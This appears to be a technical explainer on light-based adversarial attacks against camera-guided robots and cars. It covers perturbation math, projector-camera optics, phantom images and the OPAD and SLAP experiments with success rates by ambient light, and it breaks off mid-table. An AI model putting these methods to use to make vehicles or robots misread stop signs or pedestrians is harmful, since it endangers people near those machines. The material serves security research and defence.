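# Projector and display attacks on robot vision: how digital perturbations are carried into real scenes

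## What it means to attack a robot's vision with light

A projector or display attack on robot vision is an attempt to make a camera-guided machine misread its surroundings by changing the light that reaches its camera. The attacker projects a pattern onto a surface such as a road sign, wall or tabletop, or shows it on a screen in the camera's view. The camera then passes the pattern to the software that controls the robot's movement. The attacker does not touch the robot, its software or its network. Published experiments cover cars with driver assistance, robot arms, and many image classifiers used as stand-ins for robots. The research grew out of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Researchers first computed these alterations on stored image files. Most of the difficulty lies in reproducing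 them in a physical scene, where lamps, surfaces and lenses all change the pattern before it reaches the model.

### From camera to movement

Many robots run on a chain of separate modules. A detector finds and labels objects in each camera image, a tracker links the detections across frames to follow each object over time, and a planner picks a path that a controller turns into motor commands. A light pattern acts on the detector, but the robot's response also depends on the later modules. The tracker can bridge a few bad frames, and the planner may have radar or a map to check the camera detections against.

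Newer robots, arms above all, increasingly run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that turns camera images and a language instruction directly into robot movements. One line from *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) is enough to define it:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, l)$$

At step $t$ the model, with parameters $\theta$, receives an observation $o_t$ (camera frames and sometimes joint positions) and the instruction $l$, and returns the movement $a_t$. The instruction stays the same for the whole task while the observation keeps changing. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the network into a visual encoder, which converts the image into numerical features, a language model, which combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder. In *RT-2* (2023), an early VLA from Google DeepMind, the decoder outputs text tokens, the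 units in which a language model produces words; some later models generate continuous movements. The encoder is the main entry point for a manipulated image. The model need not produce a list of detected objects that an engineer could inspect or check against a second sensor before the motors move.

Both kinds of robot work in a closed loop, in which each action changes the next camera image. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a small error at one step can alter the next observation and grow over a long task. The loop can also help the robot, because an arm that reaches slightly wide gets a new view of the cup and a chance to correct its reach, unless the pattern also works from the new angle.

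### Computing a wrong answer

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, state the attacker's problem in its usual form. For an image $x$ and a classifier $f$, find

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

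that is, the smallest change $\delta$ that alters the answer. The subscript $p$ sets what "small" means: with $p = \infty$, for instance, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Written this way the attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack replaces the condition with $f(x+\delta) = t$ for a class $t$ that the attacker picks, and it is harder to carry out, particularly when $t$ has little in common with the true class.

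*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of a tiny $\delta$ to addition over very many inputs. Take a toy classifier that receives an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the total for the class "speed limit" is −2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 12%. Now shift every number by 1/255, one step on the scale of an ordinary image file, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This change is invisible to people, but it raises the total by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9, to 3.9, which gives a probability of 98%.

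Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick, and gave a one-step recipe for it:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ measures the model's error on the correct label $y$, its gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases that error, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its positive and negative contributions to the error cancel, so the attacker has to know which way to change each pixel value.

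How an attacker finds an effective perturbation depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internals to compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe the outputs. One option is then to search by trial and error. Hu, Shi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Color Projection*, varied the position, colour and strength of a coloured beam and kept whatever lowered the classifier's confidence, using only its label and confidence score. Another option is to compute the perturbation on a different model, which often works because different networks tend to misclassify the same examples. The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is less clear for VLAs because, according to Li and colleagues, most of them reuse a visual encoder pretrained on image-text data and leave it frozen or nearly so. An attacker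 who has never had access to the robot's model may therefore still have a close copy of the part that processes camera images.

### From pixels to scenes

All of the above assumes that the attacker can write to the image. A physical attacker cannot. Whoever stands in the street with a projector controls neither the sensor nor the data that leave it, only something in front of the lens. *VIPA* (2026), a study of projector attacks, puts the difference into a formula. The model receives not $x + \delta$ but

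$$I_{x',v} = \pi_c\left(\pi_p(x'), s, v\right)$$

where $x'$ is the picture sent to the projector, $\pi_p$ the projector's conversion of it into light, $s$ the scene the light falls on, and $\pi_c$ the camera's recording of the result from viewpoint $v$. The attacker chooses $x'$ and has to live with everything else.

The digital-to-physical gap is the loss of effect when a perturbation computed on pixels is reproduced in a real scene and photographed again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, were the first to measure it for small perturbations. They printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone in normal indoor light, and ran the crops through Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Accuracy on photographs of unaltered prints was 79.8%. With a one-step method and changes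 of up to 16 of 255 levels, accuracy was 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photographs, so the attack lost almost none of its effect. A stronger method, which takes many small steps towards the class the model rated least likely, cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. Finely tuned patterns depend on exact relations between pixel values, which the camera does not preserve. Blur, noise and image compression undid far more of the attacks than changes in brightness or contrast did.

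*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with a newer phone and identified printing distortion as the main obstacle. It addressed this by computing the error from the model's predictions on real photographs of the prints. Many of the resulting patterns reduced accuracy to zero in the photographs but worked poorly as digital files. An attack can therefore work better as a file or in a photograph, depending on which the attacker used to optimise it.

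Kurakin's team had photographed flat sheets from straight ahead. To survive a moving camera, a pattern has to work from many positions, and the standard method for this is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. EOT optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many simulated viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions:

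$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\left[\log P(y^* \mid \tau(x')) - \lambda\, d(\tau(x'), \tau(x))\right]$$

$T$ is the range of transformations, $\tau$ is a random draw from it, and $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants. The term $d$ is the visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference relative to the attack's success. At each step the program draws a batch of transformations and follows the average gradient. Athalye's team 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed this way, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100. A wider range $T$ generally requires a stronger and more visible perturbation.

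Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, argued that synthetic transformations may miss physical effects, so they included real photographs of road signs in the optimisation. They also confined the pattern to the sign, because an attacker cannot alter the background, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign produced the intended wrong label in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The team had built the sign classifier they attacked and had full access to it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), other researchers soon showed that these stickers did not fool the detectors of the time, which must locate a sign as well as classify it. Eykholt's team later extended the method to attack one detector, YOLO.

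### Paper, projector, screen

Stickers stay where someone has put them. Light does not, and that is much of its appeal to an attacker.

| Carrier | What it can change | How fast | From where | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Replaces the colours of the area it covers, lighter or darker, as far as the printer can match them | Not at all once printed | Someone must reach the object | The patch itself |
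| Projected light | Adds light to surfaces already in the scene; cannot darken them | With every projected frame | Any place with a clear line to the surface | None once the lamp is off |
| Screen | Shows any picture inside its own frame and nothing outside it | With every displayed frame | Anywhere, if the attacker controls what the screen shows | None at the scene once the picture changes |

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) classifies projection as non-invasive because nobody has to alter the object. Its main weakness, according to the survey, is that other light in the scene competes with it. SLAP, a projector attack on stop signs, worked only in fairly dim surroundings.

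The first projector experiments came from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) pointed a projector and a webcam at a printed picture of a horse and projected a black grid of 32 by 32 squares with one square coloured. A search procedure proposed positions and colours for that square. The projector showed each candidate, the webcam photographed the result and a classifier scored the photograph. The search then kept the more damaging candidates and varied them. It needed no gradients, and because it tested each candidate on the real scene, it needed no model of the optics. The classifier's probability for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. When a toy car replaced the print, "automobile" fell from 89% to 43% and "truck" rose to 57%.

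A second, more careful round of tests was less favorable to the method. Nichols and Jasper took ten figurines, one for each of the model's classes, and compared the searched pattern with plain white light and a randomly placed square. Light disrupted the classification of six figurines, while the scores for the other four stayed at about 100% under every projection. For those six, plain white light often worked as well as either pattern. It cut the airplane's score from 1.000 to 0.151, and the searched pattern cut it to 0.133. For the cat, white light was slightly more damaging than the searched pattern. The searched pattern was clearly better only for the dog (0.386 against 0.512). Much of the effect therefore came from brightness rather than the pattern's adversarial design. The classifier was also a small model for tiny images, and its output varied considerably with the figurine's position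 even when the projector added no light.

Nichols and Jasper ran into several physical limits. A projector can only add light, so it cannot show black or turn a dark surface white. The surface's texture also tints the light it reflects, and the camera adjusts its colour balance in response to the attack. *SPAA* (2020) added that subtle patterns do not usually survive projection and capture unless the attacker models that process while computing them. Later attacks have improved a good deal on a single coloured square. However, *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes that most light-based attacks have targeted convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition, often on narrow tasks such as reading traffic signs. Their success rates may not hold for the models in current robots.

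### Phantoms

A projector or screen can also fool a vision system with an ordinary image that contains no computed perturbation. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) defines a phantom as a depthless image of an object, such as a pedestrian or road sign, that a vision system mistakes for a real one. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.) A pedestrian projected onto the road made a Tesla on Autopilot brake. A stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard caused a Tesla on Autopilot to stop in the middle of the road.

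A phantom looks like the same object to a person and a network, whereas a computed pattern usually means nothing to a person and works because of the particular way a network adds up its inputs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes the phantom attack as exploiting the model's intended function, since the model correctly recognises a picture of a stop sign. The attacker needs no access to the model and no expertise in machine learning. The digital-to-physical gap should also matter less, because a red octagon is still a red octagon after some blur and a colour shift, while a pattern of single-level pixel changes may not survive them. Training a model to ignore small perturbations would not help against phantoms. The robot needs evidence that the object has depth or belongs where it appears. Nassi's team suspected that Tesla's software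 followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked for what the camera detected even when radar did not confirm it.

### Two ways to count success

The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the perception model errs as the attacker intended, and it depends heavily on the test. Hu and colleagues reported rates of 97.60% in simulation, 100% indoors and 82.14% outdoors for their coloured beam. The simulated beam was a four-sided patch of colour, while the physical one covered the whole object, so the higher indoor rate does not show that moving indoors made the attack stronger.

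The task success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. The attack success rate can overstate or understate how much an attack lowers the task success rate. Suppose a tracker drops a stop sign only after five misread frames in a row. If 84.8% of frames are misread, as in the sticker test, and the errors are independent, all five frames in a given run are misread only 44% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be higher. Conversely, a few bad frames as a gripper closes can ruin a task that was going well. With a VLA there may be no label to get wrong, only a movement that is slightly off, so Liu and colleagues want evaluations to follow an attack through to the final state of the environment.

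Task success also needs a baseline, for the same reason Nichols and Jasper needed their white light. In simulated trials in *VLAGuard* (2026), OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, failed 23.2% of its tasks with no attack, 49.5% with a random patch in view and 100% with an optimised patch. Reporting only the last figure would credit the optimisation with failures that also occur with a random patch. Results also depend on the model attacked. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), OpenVLA completed at most 7% of tasks in every simulated task set under one patch attack, while another VLA, π0, still completed 40% in one set.

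## How projected light changes what a camera records

Engineers understood most of the optics of projector attacks well before the first one, because projection mapping, which covers buildings, statues or furniture with projected pictures, poses the same problem. Its standard tool is the projector-camera system, a projector and a camera aimed at the same scene and treated as one chain from projected pixel to recorded pixel. Grundhöfer and Iwai (2018), in *Recent Advances in Projection Mapping Algorithms, Hardware and Applications*, point out that manufacturers design projectors for a flat, uniformly white, motionless screen in a dark room, conditions that a coloured road sign in daylight does not meet.

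### From projected pixel to recorded pixel

For each pixel and each colour channel $j$ (red, green or blue), the computer sends the projector a signal $f_j$ between 0 and 1. The projector's light output rises nonlinearly with this signal. *DPCS* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a simulator of projector-camera systems, models the output as a power curve, $P f_j^{\gamma_p}$, where $P$ is the projector's full output and the exponent $\gamma_p$ is its gamma. With a gamma of 2.2, a common value, a signal of 0.5 produces about 22% of full output.

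The lens then spreads each pixel's light over its neighbours. *GS-ProCams* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) approximates this blur with a single 5 by 5 grid of weights, $\kappa$, fitted to photographs, although real blur varies across the image. Blur has little effect on a broad patch of colour but greatly weakens the fine-grained patterns of digital attacks. For example, a checkerboard might alternate between pixels one step lighter and one step darker than the average. If the lens spread each pixel's light evenly over a 5 by 5 block, each point would receive 13 shares of one sign and 12 of the other, and 1/25 of the contrast would survive. A real lens keeps more of the light in the centre, so more of the contrast survives.

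Distance and tilt weaken the light on its way to the surface, and the surface reflects only part of what arrives. Albedo is the fraction of incoming light that a surface reflects, per colour channel: red paint has a high albedo for red and a low one for green and blue. The albedo multiplies the light, so a stronger projector does not even out a patterned wall, as Nayar, Peri and colleagues, in *A Projection System with Radiometric Compensation for Screen Imperfections*, observed. The camera's channels also do not line up exactly with the projector's. Some of the projector's green light registers as red, for example. Nayar's team put the surface's colour and this overlap into a single matrix, with one entry for each pair of camera channel $c$ and projector channel $j$:

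$$V_{cj} = \int e_j(\lambda)\, s(\lambda)\, q_c(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

At each wavelength $\lambda$, $e_j$ is the strength of the projector's light in channel $j$, $s$ is the fraction of that light the surface reflects towards the camera, and $q_c$ is the sensitivity of camera channel $c$. Each point on the surface has its own nine numbers.

Sunlight and lamps fall on the same point, and their reflection adds a constant $b_c$. The camera multiplies the total by its exposure, rescales the channels to balance the colours, applies a tone curve that brightens the darker values, and cuts off whatever exceeds its maximum. The whole chain is then

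$$I_c = \mathrm{clip}\left[\left(g\,w_c\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{d^2}\sum_{j}V_{cj}\left(\kappa * P f_j^{\gamma_p}\right)+b_c\right)\right)^{1/\gamma_c}\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| $I_c$ | Recorded value in camera channel $c$, from 0 to 1 | Everything below |
| $f_j$ | Signal sent to projector channel $j$, from 0 to 1 | The attacker's pattern |
| $P$, $\gamma_p$ | Projector's full output and gamma | The attacker's choice of projector |
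| $\kappa *$ | Blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours | The projector's lens and focus |
| $\theta$, $d$ | Angle at which the light strikes the surface (0 is head-on) and the distance it travels | Where the projector stands |
| $V_{cj}$ | How strongly projector channel $j$ registers in camera channel $c$ after reflection | The surface and both devices |
| $b_c$ | Reflected ambient light, plus the faint glow of a projector showing black | The scene, mostly |
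| $g$, $w_c$, $\gamma_c$ | Exposure, white balance and tone curve | The robot's camera |
| clip | Cuts values off at 0 and 1 | The robot's camera |

Published models simplify this chain differently. The equation above leaves out light that bounces from one object onto another. *DPCS* traces this light path by path, while *GS-ProCams* includes it in an extra colour term. However, *DPCS* assumes that the projector is the only light source in the scene, which is more realistic in a laboratory than on a street.

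### A floor and a ceiling

Because a projector can only add light, every pixel at a fixed camera setting records at least the value that ambient light alone would give. This minimum is the main constraint on the attacker. *High-Contrast Projection Mapping under Light Field Illumination* (Fujimura, Kusuyama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dark parts of a projected picture wash out in a lit room, which lowers the contrast. *Projection Mapping under Environmental Lighting by Replacing Room Lights with Heterogeneous Projectors* (2024) found the lowest contrast under ordinary room lighting and the highest in the dark.

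The ceiling is the projector's full output. Write $z_j$ for the light that reaches the surface in channel $j$ and $z_{\max}$ for the most the projector can deliver there. Before the camera applies its own settings, the colours that an attacker can produce at one pixel are

$$\{\,Vz + b \;:\; 0 \le z_j \le z_{\max}\,\}$$

The colours a projector can produce at one camera pixel form a slanted box in the camera's red-green-blue space. One corner is the ambient colour $b$, and three edges run from it in the directions of the projector's red, green and blue light after reflection. The box is large on a white wall and thin on red paint, where it lies along the red axis. Where an object blocks the projector's beam, the box shrinks to a single point. According to *SPAA*, a two-step attack that computes its perturbation digitally and then looks for a matching projection can require changes in shadows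 or beyond the projector's range, which no projection can produce.

The attacker can darken parts of the scene by projecting a uniform grey from the start and then dimming it in those parts. They become darker than they were under the grey, but never darker than under ambient light alone. If the camera sets its own exposure, a bright patch can also make it lower $g$, which darkens the rest of the image.

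Law, Aliaga and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptually Based Appearance Modification for Compliant Appearance Editing*, studied the same limits for projection mapping. They call a target colour compliant if the surface's albedo times the available projector light is enough to produce it in every channel. A projector can hardly make a pure red surface look blue, because the surface reflects almost no blue light. This is true even if the blue is darker overall than the red, since the shortage is in the blue channel. More light would help only to the extent that the surface reflects some blue.

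### Surfaces that resist

A projected pattern changes pixel values less on a dark surface than on a light one, even though its relative contrast is the same on both. The relative contrast is the same because albedo multiplies room light and projector light alike. But a perception model receives pixel values, and with a camera gamma of 2.2, these change only about a quarter as much on a surface of albedo 0.05 as on a perfectly white one under the same light. Sensor noise and rounding are then larger relative to the change.

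Strongly coloured surfaces narrow the range of colours a projector can produce in the camera image, because they reflect any projected mixture as nearly the same colour. They can also leave little room to brighten that colour. A bright red shirt, for example, may already read close to the camera's maximum in red.

A glossy surface reflects much of the projector's light in one direction, like a mirror. A camera outside that path receives little of the light, and a camera in it records glare that hides the pattern. In *Shadowless Projection Mapping for Tabletop Workspaces with Synthetic Aperture Projector* (2026), a single projector produced strong reflections even on a relatively matte tabletop, which distorted the picture from certain angles. Spreading the same picture over 25 weaker projectors suppressed these reflections.

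On surfaces that are already bright, the camera's maximum pixel value limits how much a projector can brighten the image. If the camera records a white sheet in sunlight at 245 out of 255, an attacker can add at most 10 levels, however powerful the projector.

### One request, two surfaces

Suppose a digital attack requires lowering a pixel's red value by 20 and raising its green and blue values by 30 each, on a scale of 0 to 255. One surface is matte red and reflects 60% of red light and 5% of green and blue, while the other is matte white and reflects 80% of all three. Before the camera applies its tone curve, room light reflected by a perfect white surface would fill 0.3 of the camera's range, and the projector at full power would add another 0.3 in each channel. The camera and projector both have a gamma of 2.2, and the example ignores blur and mixing between channels.

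On the red surface, the red channel receives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 from the room. The tone curve turns this into $0.18^{1/2.2} = 0.459$, or 117 on the 0–255 scale. With the projector at full power, the room and projector light add up to 0.36, which the camera records as 160. The other values follow in the same way.

| | Red surface (R, G, B) | White surface (R, G, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with the projector off | 117, 38, 38 | 133, 133, 133 |
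| Reading at full projector power | 160, 52, 52 | 183, 183, 183 |
| Change the attack asks for | −20, +30, +30 | −20, +30, +30 |
| Change delivered, starting with the projector off | 0, +14, +14 | 0, +30, +30 |
| Change delivered, starting from a projected grey of 140 | −13, +10, +10 | −15, +30, +30 |

On the white surface, the projector can reproduce all of the attack except the darkening. On the red surface, the attack also loses more than half of its green and blue. A projector about 2.6 times as strong would supply the missing green and blue, but no projector could remove any red when starting from the room light. Starting from the grey level instead recovers most of the darkening on both surfaces, but on the red one it further limits how much green and blue the projector can add.

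Ignoring the projector's gamma curve weakens the perturbation further. If an attacker wants to add 30 levels to the white surface and sends the projector a signal of 30, the camera records an increase of only about half a level, because that signal produces 0.9% of the full light. The required signal is about 196, which the attacker has to find by working backwards from the desired change in the camera image to the projector signal.

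### OPAD: inverting the chain

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, built an attack around this inversion and named it OPAD. Their equipment was a 3,600-lumen projector, an ordinary digital camera and a laptop. They write the chain as

$$g = \mathcal{T}(f) = V\mathcal{M}(f) + b$$

where $f$ is now the whole pattern sent to the projector, $g$ is the whole recorded image (no longer the exposure), $\mathcal{M}$ is the projector's response curve, and $V$ and $b$ have the same roles as before. The blur and the camera's tone curve have no terms of their own.

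To fit the model to a scene, the team projected and photographed six images. One was a uniform grey and three others each raised a single colour channel, and the differences between these photographs showed how the channels mix. The other two, a lighter grey and an image containing all 256 signal levels, gave the response curve. This curve depends on the projector and not on the scene, so it is the same at every pixel, and the single image with all the levels replaced 256 separate photographs.

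OPAD then wraps around an ordinary digital attack. It starts from a scene under uniform projected light, which gives the clean image $g_0$, and looks for a change $\eta$ to that image. In each round the digital attack proposes a change, and OPAD replaces it with the nearest thing the projector can do:

$$\eta \leftarrow \mathcal{T}\left(\left[\mathcal{T}^{-1}(g_0+\eta)\right]_{[0,1]}\right) - g_0$$

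In each round, OPAD adds the proposed change to the clean image, computes the projector signal that would produce the result, clips that signal to the range from 0 to 1, and computes what the camera would then record, which becomes the starting point for the next round. The digital attack was usually projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient-sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times in small amounts while keeping the total change within a limit. (The word "projected" here has nothing to do with projectors.) The team used only a middle range of signals. At the dark end, the response curve is so flat that a tiny error in the photograph implies a large error in the signal, and at the bright end, a small change in the signal gives a large change in light. To cope with blur, they often gave whole blocks of pixels, such as 8 by 8, the same update.

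### What OPAD could and could not attack

The main experiment used four real objects and two convolutional classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which were already several years old in 2021. For each object, the team attempted 16 white-box targeted attacks, trying four target labels on each classifier with each of two ways of limiting the size of the change.

| Successes out of 4 | Cardigan | Basketball | Mug | Teddy bear |
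|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wool | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Buckler (a small shield) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

OPAD succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts, or 48%. The choice of classifier made little difference (17 of 32 on VGG-16 and 14 of 32 on ResNet-50), as did the method of limiting the change (16 successes against 15). The choice of object made a large difference. Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that the optics, rather than the optimisation, limit the attack.

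The argument for this uses a simplified classifier that adds up weighted pixel values and chooses between two classes. An attack succeeds only if the projector can produce a change that stays under the size limit and pushes the total across the boundary between the classes. When $V$ is close to singular, meaning that the camera records different projector colours as nearly the same colour, the set of changes the projector can produce is so thin that it may not extend across the boundary. Saturated or reflective objects, such as a bright red shirt or an apple, are expected to be hard to attack for this reason. Fabrics and rough surfaces should be easy to attack.

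The cardigan fits this account well, and so does the mug if it was glazed. The teddy bear fits less well, because it was the hardest object to attack even though plush, like the cardigan, is a fabric. Resemblance between the object and the target label also seems to matter. All three successful attacks on the bear made the classifier label it "wool", and three of the four on the mug made it "whiskey jug". The experiment used only one object of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of the surface from that of the label. The paper's claim that OPAD reveals exactly which objects can be attacked therefore holds for the simplified classifier and is a reasonable guide for deep networks.

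A comparison with an earlier projector attack gives more direct evidence that the inversion itself matters. The earlier attack was designed for face recognition and corrects colours with one formula for the whole image. The team used both methods to try to make a classifier assign 15 randomly chosen labels to a real book. OPAD succeeded on 10 labels, and the earlier method succeeded on 3 of those 10. The team had adapted the earlier method to the same classifier, so only the optical model differed. The gap is wide, though the test covered only one object and one network.

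Another test left out the constraint on reachable colours. The computed image of the cardigan then contained colours that the projector could not produce, and VGG-16 labelled it "vestment". With the constraint, VGG-16 labelled both the computed image and the photograph of the actual projection "sweatshirt", so the simulation predicted the real scene more accurately.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues also found that they could not make the pattern unnoticeable, and they describe their patterns as not too strong but still visible. A digital attack only has to change the image enough to cross the classifier's boundary, while OPAD also has to make up for the change lost to the projector and the surface. Getting the classifier to label the book a "comic book" took an allowed change of 1.0 on the paper's scale, and "pretzel" took 1.5. At smaller settings, the classifier still labeled it "book" or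 mislabeled it "packet", which was not the target.

OPAD's last tests used a real metal stop sign and a classifier trained on German traffic signs. Under the computed light, the classifier labeled the sign "speed limit 60", even after the team moved the camera by 30 degrees, and the attack failed only when the camera zoomed out a long way. *VIPA* still lists OPAD among the methods that do not hold up across viewpoints, which is fair, since OPAD computes its pattern for a single view and the test covered one sign. The team also changed the camera's ISO setting, which controls how strongly it amplifies the sensor's signal. A pattern computed at ISO 800 worked from 200 to 1600. At 3200, many pixels reached the camera's maximum value, the pattern was lost in those clipped areas, and the classifier labeled the sign "stop" again.

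## Ambient light and exposure: how bright the attack must be

The attacker chooses the projector and the pattern but usually can't control the room light or daylight on the target. Published measurements suggest that an attack with an ordinary office projector starts to fail at a few hundred lux of ambient light. Many rooms are darker than that, as are roads after dusk, but roads in daytime are far brighter.

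### The projector's share of the light

Lumens measure the total visible light that a projector emits. Illuminance is the visible light falling on a surface per unit area, measured in lux (lumens per square metre). A 2,000-lumen projector therefore puts 2,000 lux on a one-square-metre picture and 500 lux on a four-square-metre one. The smaller picture looks clear in an office, where the ambient illuminance is about 500 lux, but is hardly visible on a sunny day, at about 18,000 lux. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports these reference values and detailed measurements of how ambient light affects a projector attack.

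If the projector emits $\Phi$ lumens over a picture of area $A$, and the ambient illuminance is $E_a$, the projector's share of the light on the target is

$$s = \frac{E_p}{E_p + E_a}, \qquad E_p = \frac{\Phi}{A}$$

The projector's share of the light is a useful measure because it does not depend on exposure time or the surface's albedo, which both scale projector light and ambient light by the same factor.

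Lovisotto's team used a projector rated at 4,000 lumens, which emitted about 2,200 in its default settings. From 2 metres away and at maximum zoom, it put roughly 800 lux of white light on a real stop sign 60 cm across. These figures imply a projected image of about 2.75 square metres, so about a tenth of the light hit the sign. The table gives the projector's share of the light at 800 lux. Its last column shows the pixel value of a grey surface with the projector off, assuming a camera with a gamma of 2.2, set so that the same surface has a value of 200 out of 255 under full white projection.

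| Ambient light | Example | Projector's share | Reading with the projector off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | Lecture hall, slightly dimmed | 87% | 79 |
| 180 lux | Lecture hall, normal lighting | 82% | 93 |
| 300 lux | Same hall with a floodlight on the sign | 73% | 111 |
| 440 lux | Slightly brighter than sunset on a clear day (about 400) | 65% | 125 |
| 600 lux | Slightly brighter than an office | 57% | 136 |
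| 18,000 lux | Sunny day | 4% | 196 |

The attacker can set the pixel anywhere between the value in the last column and 200, a range of 121 levels at 120 lux, 64 at 600 lux and 4 on a sunny day (18,000 lux). To supply the same share of the light on that sunny day as it does at 120 lux, the projector would have to deliver 120,000 lux, or 150 times as much light. Direct midday sun is several times brighter than 18,000 lux and would require even more.

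The projector's share of the light also falls as distance and picture size increase. With the same lens setting, a picture's width and height both grow in proportion to the distance, so moving the projector from 2 to 4 metres away cuts its light from 800 to 200 lux. Its share then falls from 87% to 63% at 120 lux of ambient light, and from 57% to 25% at 600 lux. A lens with a higher throw ratio (distance divided by picture width) keeps the picture small from further away. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that, with throw ratios of about 3, a 5,000-lumen projector could deliver 800 lux from 7.5 metres and a 12,000-lumen one from 13 metres. With any lens, the lumens needed rise in proportion to the target's area.

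### How SLAP computes a pattern

SLAP (Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations) aims to stop a network from recognising a stop sign while a projector lights it. Lovisotto and colleagues first needed to know which colours the projector could produce on the sign under a given ambient light. They fitted a project-and-capture model, which predicts the camera image produced by a given projected pattern, whereas OPAD writes out the optics as an equation.

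They projected 27 plain colours onto the sign, one for every combination of three levels of red, green and blue, and filmed the results with a webcam. For each colour $c_s$ already on the sign and each projected colour $c_p$, they averaged the matching pixels to get the recorded colour $c_o$. A small neural network $\mathcal{P}$ with two hidden layers then learned to predict the third value from the other two:

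$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{c_s, c_p} \left\| \mathcal{P}_\theta(c_s, c_p) - c_o \right\|_1$$

Filming and fitting each took under two minutes. The model mostly predicted shades of red on the red parts of the sign and also predicted bluer colours on the white parts, which is consistent with the albedo argument in the previous section. Because the model works colour by colour, it ignores a pixel's position on the sign and does not represent blur.

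The team then optimised the projected pattern $w$ through this model and the target network $f$ together:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T,\, m \sim M}\, J\big(f(t + m \cdot \mathcal{P}(x, w))\big) + \lambda \left\| \mathcal{P}(x, w) - x \right\|_p + \mathrm{TV}(w)$$

Here $x$ is the image of the unlit sign, $t$ is a random road background, and $m$ is a random placement of the sign in it. For a classifier, $J$ is the probability of "stop sign", and for a detector it is the sum of the scores of all boxes with that label. The average over $t$ and $m$ is the EOT step, which covers viewing angles up to 30 degrees, small rotations, brightness changes of up to 13 levels out of 255, and signs between 25 and 90 pixels wide. The term with $\lambda$ limits how far the lit sign departs from its normal appearance.

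The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring parts of the pattern. Penalising it favours smooth patterns, which are less affected by blur, an effect the colour model does not include. The team also restricted the pattern to a grid of 25 by 25 cells, each a single colour, so that one pattern could work from several distances.

### SLAP's results at five light levels

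The team ran this procedure at 120, 180, 300, 440 and 600 lux, using the ceiling lights of a lecture theatre and a floodlight. They attacked two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two small traffic-sign classifiers, Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN, which Eykholt's team had used for its sticker attacks. A phone on a stabiliser filmed the lit sign from 1 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 30 degrees to either side. The colour model had been fitted using a webcam, so the patterns had to work on a different camera.

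The attack succeeded in a frame if the network did not recognise the stop sign. Each figure below is the success rate of a pattern tested on the network it was optimised on, over at least 3,438 frames.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
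| 440 lux | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
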